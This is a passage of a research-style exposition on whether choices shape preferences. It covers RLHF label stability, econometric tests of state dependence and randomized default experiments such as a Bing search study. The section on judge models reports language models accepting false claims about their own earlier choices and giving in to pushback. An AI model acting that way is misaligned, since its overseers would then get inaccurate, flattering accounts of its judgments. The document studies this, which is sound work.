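P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r_A − r_B)))

The induced shift of 0.98 in the original dinner example depends on β staying at 1. But the same choices, six in ten without the default and eight in ten with it, also fit a constant score difference of 0.41, with β rising from 1 to about 3.4. In that case, the month of defaults made the user more consistent without making them like A any better.

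Repeating the experiment with forced dinners could show that the dinners caused the rise from six to eight in ten, but not whether they changed the preference or the planner. Comparisons between other dishes might help. If the user had become more consistent in general, they should also choose more consistently between C and D, whereas a new liking for A need not affect that choice. But this test assumes that a person is equally consistent about all dishes, which would be false for a user who has built a habit around A alone.

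## Unstable preference labels in language model training

Companies that train chat assistants pay raters to compare answers, one pair after another. If choosing can change what people want, a rater's early choices may influence the later ones, and the assistant learns from both. Recent experiments show that raters often fail to notice when someone misrepresents their choice, and that the usual test of a reward model can miss a large share of bad labels. These experiments have not directly measured whether early choices influence later ones.

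### From a rater's click to a training signal

The Bradley–Terry formula converts the reward model's scores for a pair of answers into the probability that the rater would choose the answer they did. Training then adjusts the model to minimize the average loss across pairs, where each pair's loss is −ln P(chosen over rejected) (*Preference Instability in Reward Models*, 2026). If the model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.8, the loss for that pair is 0.22. If the rater had chosen the other answer, the loss would be 1.61, and training would push the two scores toward each other.

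The dinner user kept choosing between the same two dishes, but a rater usually sees new answers each time. An earlier choice can therefore affect a later one only through something the pairs have in common, such as length or tone. A rater would have an induced preference if they picked a long answer because it happened to be correct, explained that it was "thorough", and favored long answers from then on. A rater who got tired and started to judge by length would produce the same pattern of labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers this second possibility, that changes in a rater's state during the work systematically distort labels. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that the design of the interface can also change the preferences people express.

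Researchers can check whether preference labels are stable by asking people to repeat their comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. Where they had first called one answer only slightly better, 17 of 29 repeats agreed, or 59 percent. Preferences that never change can produce agreement rates this low. Someone who always has an 80 percent chance of picking the answer they like better will make the same choice twice with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

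*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) accepts that training on weak preferences of this kind can be defensible. It is concerned with raters who have no preference at all between two answers, and with choices that depend on how the answers are worded or ordered. The standard choice models do not distinguish these cases from a weak preference.

### Raters who defended the wrong answer

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the choice-blindness method, previously used with faces and political opinions, to preference labeling. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from a public dataset released by Anthropic. After half of their choices, they saw a new page with one answer, labeled as the one they had selected, and were asked to explain why it was better. On four of these pages per person, the answer was the one they had rejected. The page did not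 include the other answer or indicate whether the displayed one had been A or B.

In 182 of the 200 swaps (91 percent), the rater did not object. Of the 50 raters, 39 objected to none of their four swaps. One rater had picked an answer about how the planet Venus came to be associated with the Devil. The next page instead showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the rater praised it as specific and accurate.

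The explanations suggest that fewer raters were fooled than the 91 percent implies:

| What the explanation referred to | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9.0% |
| The answer the rater had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The substituted answer | 42 | 21.0% |
| Neither, only general praise | 71 | 35.5% |

Raters clearly defended the wrong answer only in the 42 trials. In the 69 trials, they apparently remembered their real choice and wrote about that. Nine raters never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterward, so they may have noticed it and assumed it was a glitch. Wu used language models to sort the explanations and checked the results by hand.

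The swaps changed what raters saw after choosing, so 91 percent is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Wu argues that it doesn't matter whether a rater misses a swap or notices it and doesn't object, because the label is corrupted either way. That would be true if annotation platforms swapped answers, but they ordinarily don't.

Wu also says that choice blindness changes preferences, citing the earlier experiments with faces and voters. Wu's experiment did not test this, because raters never judged a swapped pair again. Wu leaves test–retest stability and longer-term drift to future work. It is plausible that the 42 defenses moved some raters toward the substituted answers, since participants in the face experiments chose differently when they saw the same faces again. But a change limited to one pair of answers would not affect how a rater labels the next pair.

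Wu also reports that the raters agreed with the labels already in the dataset only 56.1 percent of the time, slightly above the 50 percent expected by chance, and treats this as a sign that many labels may be unstable. However, this figure compares different people, who can disagree even if none of them ever changes their mind.

### Flipped labels that accuracy does not reveal

In a separate experiment, Wu randomly flipped some of the labels in 160,800 training pairs. Wu then trained two language models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion), as reward models on those pairs and tested them on 8,552 other pairs whose labels had not been changed.

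The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer people chose. Wu also measured the reward margin, which is the average score of the chosen answers minus that of the rejected ones. By a fitted curve, the margin halved when 16.3 percent of labels were wrong for DeBERTa and 32.6 percent for Gemma. Accuracy barely moved at low rates. These are the results for DeBERTa:

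| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently from the model with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

A short calculation explains why the two measures come apart. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and a share s of labels is then flipped. The training data will show A winning with probability

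(1 − s) × p + s × (1 − p)

If p is 0.8 and s is 0.3, this is 0.62. The best-fitting score difference falls by almost two thirds, from 1.39 to 0.49, but A still has the higher score. In a large enough dataset, random flips make the preference look weaker but don't reverse the ranking unless they affect more than half the labels.

For the same reason, a halved margin does not mean that the model has lost half of what it learned. The changed rankings are better evidence of damage. At 10 percent, the model ranked one test pair in nine differently, but nearly as many pairs went from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so accuracy changed much less than the rankings did. Some of these differences may be harmless, because two models trained on identical labels from different random starting points would also rank some pairs differently.

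Wu also checked whether worse scores lead to worse answers. Each DeBERTa reward model picked the best of up to 64 candidate answers to each of 200 prompts, and the model trained without flipped labels judged the picks. With no labels flipped, choosing from 64 candidates improved the judged score by 0.335. With half the labels flipped, the improvement vanished. Because the judge was itself a reward model, these results measure agreement with that model and are only indirect evidence of whether people would have liked the answers. The corrupted models' own scores for their picks kept rising with the number of candidates, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two. An engineer who watched only those scores would think that selection was working.

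Which labels are wrong matters as much as how many. Wu again flipped 30 percent of the labels, this time choosing either the pairs with the largest reward margins or those with the smallest. Flipping the large-margin pairs left most of the signal intact in both architectures, while flipping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed it. For DeBERTa, flipping the small-margin pairs changed the ranking of 40 percent of test pairs, almost as many as flipping half of all labels at random.

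This result is worrying if raters are most changeable on close pairs. The repeated comparisons suggest they are, though 29 "slightly better" judgments are too few to show how much more changeable. In the Swedish political experiments, people also mostly accepted false answers on items where they had been less confident. But flipping every label in the closest group is a severe test, because a rater who is merely unsure would label many of those pairs correctly, and different raters would make different mistakes.

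### Tests that found the flips

Two statistical tests detected effects of label flipping that accuracy had missed. The more sensitive one compared five models trained on flipped labels with five trained on the original labels, and found a significant difference even at the 10 percent flip rate (p < 0.01). The other, McNemar's test, needs only one model of each kind. It uses the test pairs that only one of the two models gets right, and checks whether one model makes significantly more of the errors on those pairs. It found a significant difference in 64 percent of comparisons at the 10 percent rate and in all comparisons at rates of 20 percent and above.

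Both tests need labels known to be good. Wu had these because Wu made the bad labels by flipping some of the original ones. A company with only one batch of labels has nothing to compare them with. Wu estimates that 10 to 15 percent of the original labels were wrong before any flipping, so the halving points refer only to the errors added by flipping.

Testing for induced preferences would require comparison labels from before the raters' preferences changed, or from similar raters who had not had the same experience. Even then, a significant difference would show only that the two batches of labels lead to different models. New instructions to raters could cause that difference as easily as a change in what the raters want.

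### When induced preferences raise accuracy

Wu's random flips imitate induced preferences poorly in that they are unrelated to the content of the answers, so a reward model cannot learn to predict them. If judging answers leads raters to prefer long ones, however, their labels contain a new pattern that the model can easily learn.

Suppose raters pick the longer answer 60 percent of the time in their first week and 80 percent of the time after a month. A model that always scores the longer answer higher will match 60 percent of the early labels and 80 percent of the late ones. Engineers normally test a reward model on comparisons held out from the same batch, so its measured accuracy would rise by 20 points because the raters had changed. This case lacks the protection that Wu's unflipped test labels provided. Collecting more labels wouldn't help either, because it averages out random errors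 but not a shift that the raters share.

High held-out accuracy therefore shows that the model predicts these raters' labels, but not where their preferences came from. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because it could come from unstable preferences or an unstable model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* shows that some reward models reverse their ranking when an answer is reworded without changing its meaning, even though the people they learned from may have been consistent.

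### Judges told that they chose the opposite

If human labels are this fragile, companies might use language models to judge answers instead. Wu tested fifteen models on 200 pairs of answers. Each model picked an answer and gave its reasons. The experimenter then thanked it for preferring the answer it had rejected and asked what made that answer stronger.

Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5 percent of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33 percent. All of them could detect the error by rereading the conversation, which still contained the correct choice. When Wu had the models first state only a choice, without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four of them. The most striking increase was in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. But six models still caught nearly every false statement and one improved, so the results don't show that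 judge models in general rely on their earlier reasoning.

Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the experimenter described the choice correctly but called the other answer much better and suggested reconsidering, the median model gave in 91.4 percent of the time. (This figure covers thirteen models, because a coding error spoiled the condition for two.)

Wu reports that models accepted false statements more often when their preference was weak. But Wu counted a preference as weak if it went against the human label in the dataset, which doesn't measure how firmly the model held it.

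Newer models may be harder to mislead. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models moral dilemmas and told each model that it had previously given an answer it had not in fact favored. GPT-4o then gave the planted answer a higher probability than its original one in 90 percent of trials, compared with 19 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12 percent for GPT-5.4. In the models that responded to such wording, most of the effect came from the word "your".

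Wang and Koch also report that many models kept defending a planted answer against a counterargument, and they liken this to human commitment. The comparison is doubtful because the counterargument came in a separate call, which repeated the false statement but gave the model no record of having accepted the planted answer.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, isolated the effect of showing a model its own earlier answer. This is impossible with people because they remember what they said. Gemma 3 answered questions about the latitude of cities, then answered again after receiving advice, with its first answer either visible or hidden. It changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when the first was hidden and 13.1 percent when it was visible. Seeing the first answer also made the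 model more confident in it, although it contained no new information. Because the questions were factual, the experiment shows that past behavior affects later behavior, but not that it affects preferences.

### GPT-4o after writing an essay

The best-known claim that a language model shifts its attitudes to match its behavior comes from Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*). They had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about the normal distribution. They then told it to set the essay aside and rate Putin on four questions, such as how good a leader he is overall. In the main study of 900 conversations, they ordered GPT-4o to write a particular kind of essay in half of the prompts, and in the other half told it that it could freely choose which kind to write but that one kind would be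 more useful.

The average ratings, in standard deviations, were:

| Essay | Ordered | Apparently free |
|---|---|---|
| In favor of Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the favorable and hostile essays was 1.76 when GPT-4o was ordered to write them and 2.32 when it apparently chose to. Another model's ratings of the essays indicated that better writing did not explain the difference. Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o mimics the human drive for consistency, but say this does not imply consciousness.

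The GPT-4o study's claim that its effects are far larger than those in people is misleading, because the standardized effect divides the shift by the spread in ratings, and repeated runs of one model vary much less than different students do. Apparent freedom of choice mattered for GPT-4o but made no difference in the 39-laboratory replication with people, so GPT-4o fit the textbook account of dissonance better than the students did. It may have learned the pattern from text about the theory, though the study cannot show this.

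In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first, smaller study three times and added conditions in which the user supplied the essay. GPT-4o's ratings moved toward the essay whether the model wrote it or the user supplied it. This suggests that much of the shift comes from having the text in the conversation, in which case that part is not behavior-first change. The human replication lacked this comparison because none of its students read someone else's arguments. Cummins and colleagues do not explain why apparent freedom increased the effect, because the study they repeated had not varied it. They argue only that models often respond to small changes in wording for no humanlike reason. In reply, Lehr and colleagues stand by the finding and say that new data invalidate the evidence against it.

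For someone choosing between human raters and a model, where the effect occurs matters more than its cause. Lehr and colleagues turned off ChatGPT's memory and started each conversation afresh, so an essay in one could not affect ratings in the next. Engineers can separate a model's judgments in the same way, though not a person's, by starting a new conversation for every pair of answers and leaving out the model's earlier verdicts. This would prevent one judgment from influencing the next, but it would not remove preferences the model acquired in training. A judge trained on labels from raters who had come to favor long answers would favor them too, and it could still pass a test–retest check with a nearly perfect score.

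## Statistical tests on choice records that already exist

A tester often has only a log of past choices. As the Pólya urn example showed, the tester cannot use such a log to distinguish induced preferences from prior ones without further assumptions. Economists have developed several tests for purchase records, and each is only as reliable as the assumptions it adds.

### Comparing the order of choices within people

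The order of users' dinners can help to separate state dependence from lasting differences in taste. Write 1 for an evening with A and 0 for an evening with B, and suppose that

P(A tonight) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + g × last)))

where "last" is 1 if the previous dinner was A and 0 if it was B. The constant a represents the user's lasting taste for A. It differs from person to person, and the tester doesn't know it. The number g is the effect of the last choice, which the tester assumes is the same for everyone.

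Now compare the sequences 0011 and 0101. Both start with B, end with A and contain two of each, but the two A dinners are consecutive only in the first. Let E = exp(a) and G = exp(g). After a B dinner, the chance of A is E/(1 + E). After an A dinner, it is GE/(1 + GE). Given that the first dinner was B, the probabilities of the remaining three choices are

0011: 1/(1 + E) × E/(1 + E) × GE/(1 + GE)

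0101: E/(1 + E) × 1/(1 + GE) × E/(1 + E)

The denominators are the same and the numerators are GE² and E², so the ratio is G, which equals exp(g), whatever the user's personal constant is. The chance that the first dinner was B also cancels, so the ratio is still exp(g) in a group of people with any mixture of tastes.

If 300 people show the first sequence and 200 the second, g = ln(300/200) = 0.41. The standard error is √(1/300 + 1/200) = 0.09, so the 95 percent confidence interval is 0.23 to 0.58. The sequences 1100 and 1010 give a second estimate in the same way.

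The test needs at least four consecutive choices from many people, and only people who switch provide information. It also depends on the logistic formula. Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo (2018), in *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models*, cite a proof that, for choices between two options, this kind of cancellation can identify g only if the passing influences on choice follow a logistic distribution. They also show that the test still works if people plan ahead, provided that only the last choice carries over. The future value of eating A tonight then doesn't depend on what the person ate yesterday, so it becomes part of the personal constant.

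### From g to an average effect

The same g can mean a large or a small change in behavior. A user who would order A 99 percent of the time anyway has almost no room to order it more. Aguirregabiria and Carro (2021), in *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, derived a simple formula for the average effect of the last choice:

average effect = (exp(g) − 1) × (share of people showing 010 + share showing 101)

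The average effect can be calculated from g and the share of people who show 010 or 101, because one person's effect equals exp(g) − 1 times the chance of switching from A to B times the chance of switching from B to A. People who start with B make both switches in 010, and people who start with A make both in 101. In the example, exp(g) − 1 is 0.5, so if 20 percent of users show one of these patterns in their first three dinners, having had A last time raises the chance of A by ten percentage points on average. If only 4 percent do, the average effect is two points.

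Aguirregabiria and Carro tested the method on 1,000 simulated people with widely differing tastes, who each made four choices. The true g was 1, and the true average effect was 11 percentage points.

| Method | Average estimate of g | Average estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore lasting differences between people | 3.25 | 66 points |
| Assume there are two types of people | 1.49 | 21 points |
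| Compare sequences within people | 1.01 | 12 points |

A model that allowed for the wrong kind of differences between people still nearly doubled the estimated effect. The within-person estimates were right on average but less precise, with a standard deviation of 0.29 for g.

Aguirregabiria and Carro also studied ketchup purchases by 996 households in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, in the late 1980s. Households bought the store brand 27 percent of the time when they had bought it last, and 3 percent of the time when they had last bought Heinz. Within-person comparisons gave estimates of g for the store brand of 0.32 from histories of six purchases and 0.47 from histories of eight, assuming that buying Heinz forms no habit. Effects of this size could raise a household's chance of buying the brand by at most about 8 or 12 percentage points, so most of the 24-point gap probably reflects lasting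 differences in taste. The model left out prices, and a sale that covered two purchases could look like a habit.

### A missed effect and a false alarm

The sequence test can miss a real effect. In the Pólya urn, every draw changes the probabilities of later draws, but the sequences 0011 and 0101 each have a probability of 1/30, so the test would estimate g as zero. The test measures the extra influence of the most recent choice, and in the urn all past draws have equal influence. A taste that builds up slowly over many dinners may be closer to the urn than to the logit model.

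The test can also report an effect when there is none. Suppose past dinners have no influence, but the weather in Madrid turns warm after the second of four dinners and raises the chance of ordering the cold noodle salad (A) from 0.3 to 0.7. The probability of 0011 is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.240, and that of 0101 is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.044. The test would estimate g as 1.69.

A tester can catch some cases of this kind. If the model is correct, 0010 and 0100 should be equally common, because each contains a single A dinner followed by a B dinner. In Madrid, 0010 would be more than five times as common as 0100. But if the app has just as many users in Melbourne, where the weather turns cold and the chance of ordering A falls from 0.7 to 0.3, the two sequences are equally common in the combined data, and the estimate of g is still 1.03. Analyzing the cities separately would reveal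 the problem, but a tester does not always know which groups to separate.

The estimate is also hard to interpret if g varies between people. If having A makes some users like it more and others like it less, the effects can cancel out, and the test may detect no effect even though last night's dinner affects everyone.

### Using old prices

A temporary discount can change what people buy without changing their tastes. If the discount has ended, a tester can check whether its effect on choices has ended too.

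Suppose a supplier discounted A last Friday in one town but not in a similar one nearby, and prices are now the same in both. Last Friday, 70 percent of users in the first town ordered A, compared with 50 percent in the second. This Friday, the figures are 54 and 50 percent. The discount added 20 points to last week's share and 4 points to this week's. So among people who ordered A only because of the discount, ordering it raised their chance of ordering it again by 4/20, or 20 percentage points.

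This calculation needs price changes unrelated to local demand. It also assumes that the old discount affects today's choice only through last week's order. That would be false if the discount made the normal price look expensive, or if people ordered extra portions and froze them. If self-perception theory is right, a discounted purchase may also change tastes less than one at full price.

Price changes can also help distinguish loyalty from a passing taste. Someone who buys the same margarine three times in a row may just be in a baking phase, but that explanation is less likely if a sale prompted the first purchase. Dubé and colleagues, whose study of loyalty to packaged goods was discussed at the start, concluded that temporary tastes lasting several purchases did not explain the repeat buying.

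The size of the effect was harder to establish because shopping records usually begin in the middle of a person's buying history. *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* (Simonov, Dubé and colleagues, 2019), written by a team that includes the earlier paper's three authors, examined two common shortcuts. One treats a shopper's initial brand loyalty as unrelated to their tastes, which overestimates loyalty in short records. The other assumes that nobody starts out loyal, which underestimates it. In two sets of margarine data, the errors reached a factor of 2 to 2.5, and the results suggested that the earlier paper had underestimated loyalty by more than half.

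The two shortcuts are still useful together because, in simulations, both gave estimates of zero when past purchases had no effect, and otherwise the true value lay between them. If even the lower estimate is clearly positive, past purchases probably affect later ones. To get a single estimate, Simonov and colleagues assume that shoppers' choices have settled into a stable long-run pattern, which is plausible for margarine but not for a newly launched app. The sequence test doesn't need this assumption because it compares only people who made the same first choice.

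### Switching costs in health insurance

Pakes, Porter and colleagues (2021), in *Unobserved Heterogeneity, State Dependence, and Health Plan Choices*, used price changes to estimate how much people would pay to avoid switching health plans. They studied a subsidized insurance program in Massachusetts from 2009 to 2013, in which five insurers each offered one plan.

Their method compares how many people switch to a plan with how many of those switchers later stay. Suppose 1,000 people have plan C in 2010, and 400 of them move to plan D in 2011. In 2012, D's annual premium rises by $300 relative to C's. If switching costs $150 or more, these 400 people should be at least as likely to choose D in 2012 as they were in 2011. They incurred the switching cost by choosing D in 2011 but would incur it by leaving D in 2012, a change of at least $300 in D's favor, which offsets the price rise. The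 people who moved also tend to be the ones who like D. So at least 40 percent of them, or 160 people, should stay. If only 130 do, the switching cost must be below $150.

A lower limit comes from people who leave a plan when its price rises and don't return even when the price falls below its original level.

Pakes and colleagues let each person have a different lasting preference for each plan. These preferences cancel because the method compares the same people's choices in different years. They mainly assume that the remaining, temporary influences have the same distribution every year and don't depend on past choices. They count any persistence beyond the lasting preferences as a switching cost, which makes the upper limit conservative.

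| Method | Estimated switching cost per year |
|---|---|
| Standard models without a separate preference for each person and plan | $989 to $1,527 |
| Separate preferences, with a specific formula for the passing influences | $591 (99% interval $432 to $754) |
| Separate preferences, without such a formula | $102 to $186 (99% interval $78 to $450) |

The average premium was between $575 and $740 a year, so the standard models implied that many people would pay more than a year's premium to avoid switching. These models allowed for some differences between people, in one case with up to 252 combinations of personal and plan characteristics. The lower estimates suggest that many people stayed because they liked their plan for reasons not recorded in the data.

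The difference affects predictions too. The largest plan raised its average annual premium from $701 to $1,171 and then cut it to $554. Under a smoother price path over the same two years, the lower switching-cost estimates predicted a first-year loss of market share four to five times as large as the standard estimates did. For the two years combined, the two sets of estimates gave predictions with opposite signs.

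However, a low switching cost does not show that people had their preferences before they chose. Pakes and colleagues suggest that people may want to keep a doctor they already see. If a patient met that doctor through the plan, joining the plan induced the preference, but the method would still count it as lasting because it was in place before the years being compared. The personal constant in the sequence test has the same problem. If April's default gave a user a permanent liking for A, a test on the May and June dinners would treat that liking as if the user had always had it.

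The method also does not show what keeps people from switching. They may dislike the paperwork or may not have noticed that prices changed, and neither is a preference for the plan.

### Checking whether one preference fits all purchases

Another type of test checks whether any stable preference could have produced all of a person's purchases. It doesn't need a formula for choice probabilities.

Suppose a shopper always wants more of two dishes, A and B. In March, A costs $1 and B costs $2, and the shopper buys one A and two Bs for $5. Two As and one B would have cost only $4, so the shopper must prefer the March basket. In April, the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys two As and one B, again for $5. The March basket would have cost only $4, so the shopper must prefer the April basket. These preferences contradict each other, so no stable preference can explain both purchases.

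The general version of this test checks for contradictions of any length, such as choosing X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. It needs prices and quantities for each purchase, and it assumes that the person chose the best basket they could afford and that the records are accurate.

*Habits Revealed* (Crawford, 2009) extended the approach to habits. In the simplest version, this quarter's enjoyment may depend on how much the person smoked last quarter. The price of a cigarette must then equal the value of smoking it now plus the value of its effect on the next quarter. Neither value is observable, so a computer searches for a pair of values and a discount rate that would make all the purchases consistent. A habit model of this kind fits the purchases perfectly if the search finds such numbers, and otherwise none does.

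Crawford applied three tests to each of 2,388 Spanish households that bought tobacco, using up to eight quarters of data per household. Crawford also calculated how often each test would reject purchases made at random.

| Model | Households that passed | Random purchases that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Stable tastes, with each quarter's budget taken as given | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Stable tastes, with spending planned over time | 4.6% | 3.1% |
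| Planned spending, with habits in tobacco | 24.4% | 24.6% |

The first test is very weak because relative prices varied too little for contradictions to appear. Adding habits raised the pass rate for planned spending from about 5 to 24 percent, but this is weak evidence of habits, since the habit model is so flexible that random purchases would have passed just as often. *I'll never forget my first cigarette* (2013) found that a model in which past smoking builds up a lasting stock had more predictive success with Spanish cigarette purchases than the one-quarter version.

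Households that failed the habit test may still have had habits. Crawford used national figures for prices and interest rates, but households may have faced different ones. Half of the households that failed would have passed if the interest rate had been changed by about half a percentage point.

A household that passes may not have habits either. Crawford and Polisson (2013), in *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability*, compared a model in which past consumption affects today's enjoyment with one in which people enjoy looking forward to future consumption. They proved that any finite record of prices, interest rates and purchases that fits one also fits the other. If yesterday's salad makes today's more enjoyable, an economist can instead count the extra enjoyment as yesterday's anticipation of today's salad, and the total stays the same after adjusting for discounting. Economists can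 sometimes tell the two models apart by making stronger assumptions, for instance about how a stock of past consumption builds up.

### How much tastes must have changed

When stable preferences can't explain the recorded choices, a tester can look for the smallest change in tastes that would. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2013) developed a method for this in *Prices versus Preferences* and used it to study how much of the change in tobacco consumption came from prices and how much from tastes.

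In March, the shopper could have saved $1 by replacing one B with an A but didn't, so the replacement must have made the basket worth at least $1 less to them. In April, the shopper paid $1 more to have an extra A instead of the B, so the same replacement must have been worth at least $1 to them. If a dollar mattered equally in both months, the value of having an A in place of a B rose by at least $2.

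This is a minimum, and the true change could be much larger. It also doesn't identify a cause. A falling taste for tobacco could come from health warnings, friends who quit or smoking less, and the calculation would look the same in each case. Adams and colleagues found significant differences between education groups in what people were willing to pay for tobacco.

The test can also miss a change in taste. Suppose the prices in the example were reversed, with A at $2 in March and $1 in April. The shopper would have bought more A when it became cheaper, and a stable preference would fit both purchases. Eating A in March might still have made the shopper like it more, but the lower price would be enough to explain the second basket.

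### Logs from a recommender or an assistant

All of these tests have a problem when a recommender or an assistant selects what to show, because it does so partly based on what the person chose before. In a supermarket, by contrast, every shopper sees roughly the same shelves.

Suppose the meal app puts the last dish ordered at the top of the screen, and the top position adds 0.2 to a dish's score. After an A dinner, the score difference in favor of A is a + 0.2, and after a B dinner it is a − 0.2. The sequence test would estimate g as 0.4, almost the same as in the example with 300 and 200 people, although nobody's tastes had changed. The tester would have detected a real effect of past choices on later ones, but it would come from the order of dishes on the screen.

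Including the position in the model doesn't help if the last dish ordered is always at the top, because position and last choice are then the same variable. If the rule were less rigid, the tester could try to estimate the two effects separately. But to handle other influences, such as prices, Aguirregabiria and Carro use an extension of the sequence test that requires those influences to be unrelated to a person's passing moods in any period, including earlier ones. A recommender violates this requirement by design, because a craving for A on Monday leads to an order that changes Tuesday's screen.

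Old prices and promotions remain useful if the system set them without regard to the individual user. A supplier's discount for a whole town may qualify, but a coupon for people who have stopped ordering A does not. Unlike an outside economist, a company can look up the rule that produced each screen and the information the rule used. It can then look for users with the same history who saw different options for an unrelated reason, such as a restaurant running out of B.

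Apps can also often identify a user's first order. Pakes and colleagues point out that people choosing for the first time have no earlier choice to stick to, so their preferences are easier to separate from switching costs. This is only partly true for a meal app, since a new user may have been eating A elsewhere for years.

Consistency tests become weaker as an app personalizes its menus more. A user who picks A from a menu without B reveals nothing about how A compares with B. If the app keeps removing dishes that the user passes over, the log will contain fewer choices that could contradict earlier ones. The user might look perfectly consistent while their tastes are changing, because the app no longer offers the dishes that would reveal the change.

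## Experiments that separate induced from prior preferences

A company that controls the menu can randomly assign defaults to users instead of searching its logs for accidental discounts. The groups then differ only by chance when the experiment begins. If they later differ by more than chance can explain, the default caused the difference. Random assignment alone doesn't show that the default worked through the users' own behavior, or that this behavior changed what they like.

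### The randomize-and-withdraw design

The procedure has five steps:

1. Record a baseline. For a few weeks, every user chooses between A and B from a menu with no default.
2. Randomize the behavior, or a push toward it such as a default.
3. Remove the push for everyone on the same date.
4. Wait, so that leftovers, boredom and forgotten settings have time to stop mattering.
5. Offer all groups the same neutral choice, with equal prices, no labels and the dishes in random order, and compare what they pick.

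Randomizing which dinners people eat would come closest to the forced draws that separated the two urn populations, but an app can't force people to eat a given dinner. It can usually randomize only a nudge, such as which dinner is the default. The tester should then compare everyone who had A as the default with everyone who had B, including users who ignored it. Comparing only the users who kept their default would let prior tastes bias the result, because people who already like A are more likely to keep it.

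Random assignment makes the groups comparable even without a baseline, but a baseline makes the estimate more precise. If users' baseline choices correlate at 0.5 with their later ones, adjusting for them reduces the number of users needed by a quarter. Noise in the baseline affects both groups alike, so it does not create the artifact seen in the free-choice experiments.

Here is an invented example. Of 2,000 users, half get A as the default for four weeks and half get B. The app then removes both defaults. On one evening late in the washout period, every user chooses from a neutral menu, and 58 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second choose A. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a standard error of

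√(0.58 × 0.42/1,000 + 0.50 × 0.50/1,000) = 0.022

which gives a 95 percent interval of 3.6 to 12.4 points. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the groups' choices differ by ln(0.58/0.42) − ln(0.50/0.50), or 0.32.

This experiment compares a month of A with a month of B, so it does not show which default moved people. A third group with no default would help. If 54 percent of that group chose A, each default would have shifted choices by four points. The result is also an average, so the experiment can't identify which users changed. Perhaps 80 users in every thousand switched to A permanently, or perhaps 200 came to like it and 120 grew tired of it.

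### From the default to the dinners

Suppose that while the defaults were on, the first group ate A at 65 percent of dinners and the second at 35 percent. The default moved choices by 30 points at the time and by 8 points later, so the later effect per induced choice is

0.08 / 0.30 = 0.27

For every 100 dinners an evening that the default turned from B into A, about 27 more users chose A on the test evening. Over 28 evenings, a difference of 30 points comes to 8.4 more A dinners per user, so each extra dinner accounts for about one point of the increase in a user's chance of choosing A, not 27.

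Economists call this calculation instrumental-variable scaling, and the random default is the instrument. It assumes that the default affects later choices only through what people ate. That assumption would fail if seeing A at the top of the screen every evening made it more appealing to people who never ordered it, or if users took the default as a recommendation. If 3 of the 8 points came from the implied recommendation, the dinners would account for only 5, and the effect per induced choice would be 0.17. The 8-point difference itself does not depend on this assumption, because it measures the default's total effect on later choices.

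A tester can check for these other routes by adding a group that sees A in the default position every evening but marked as sold out. If these users also choose A more often later, something other than eating it affects their choices.

A second kind of push provides another check, but the results are harder to interpret. If a default produced 0.27 later choices per induced choice and a discount only 0.10, one of them might be affecting later choices through something other than the induced choice. But self-perception theory also predicts a smaller effect from discounted dinners.

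### Bing as a default

The closest real case to the dinner experiment is a study of web search, *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited American desktop users, nearly all of whom searched with Google, and randomly varied how they came to try Bing. A browser extension recorded their searches for two months.

| Group (Google users) | What the researchers did | Bing's later share of searches |
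|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Asked people to pick a default search engine | 2.5% |
| Two-week trial | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for 14 days, then asked people to pick a default | 22% |
| Two-day default change | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left people alone | about 40% |

The group paid to use Bing for two weeks ended up using it less than the group paid for two days, probably because the two-week group had to make a choice at the end, while the two-day group could keep Bing by doing nothing. When the researchers asked people in the two-day group why they were still using Bing, 38 percent said they wanted to, and 42 percent said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort. Ending the payment removed their incentive but left Bing as their default. The dinner experiment therefore has to remove the push by using a menu with nothing preselected,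 because telling users they can change the default is not enough.

The two-week trial is the better test of a lasting change. During the trial, its participants made 60 percent of their searches on Bing, compared with about 2 percent in the active-choice group, a difference of about 58 percentage points. The later difference was 19.5 points. Dividing it by 58 gives about 0.34 later Bing searches per induced search.

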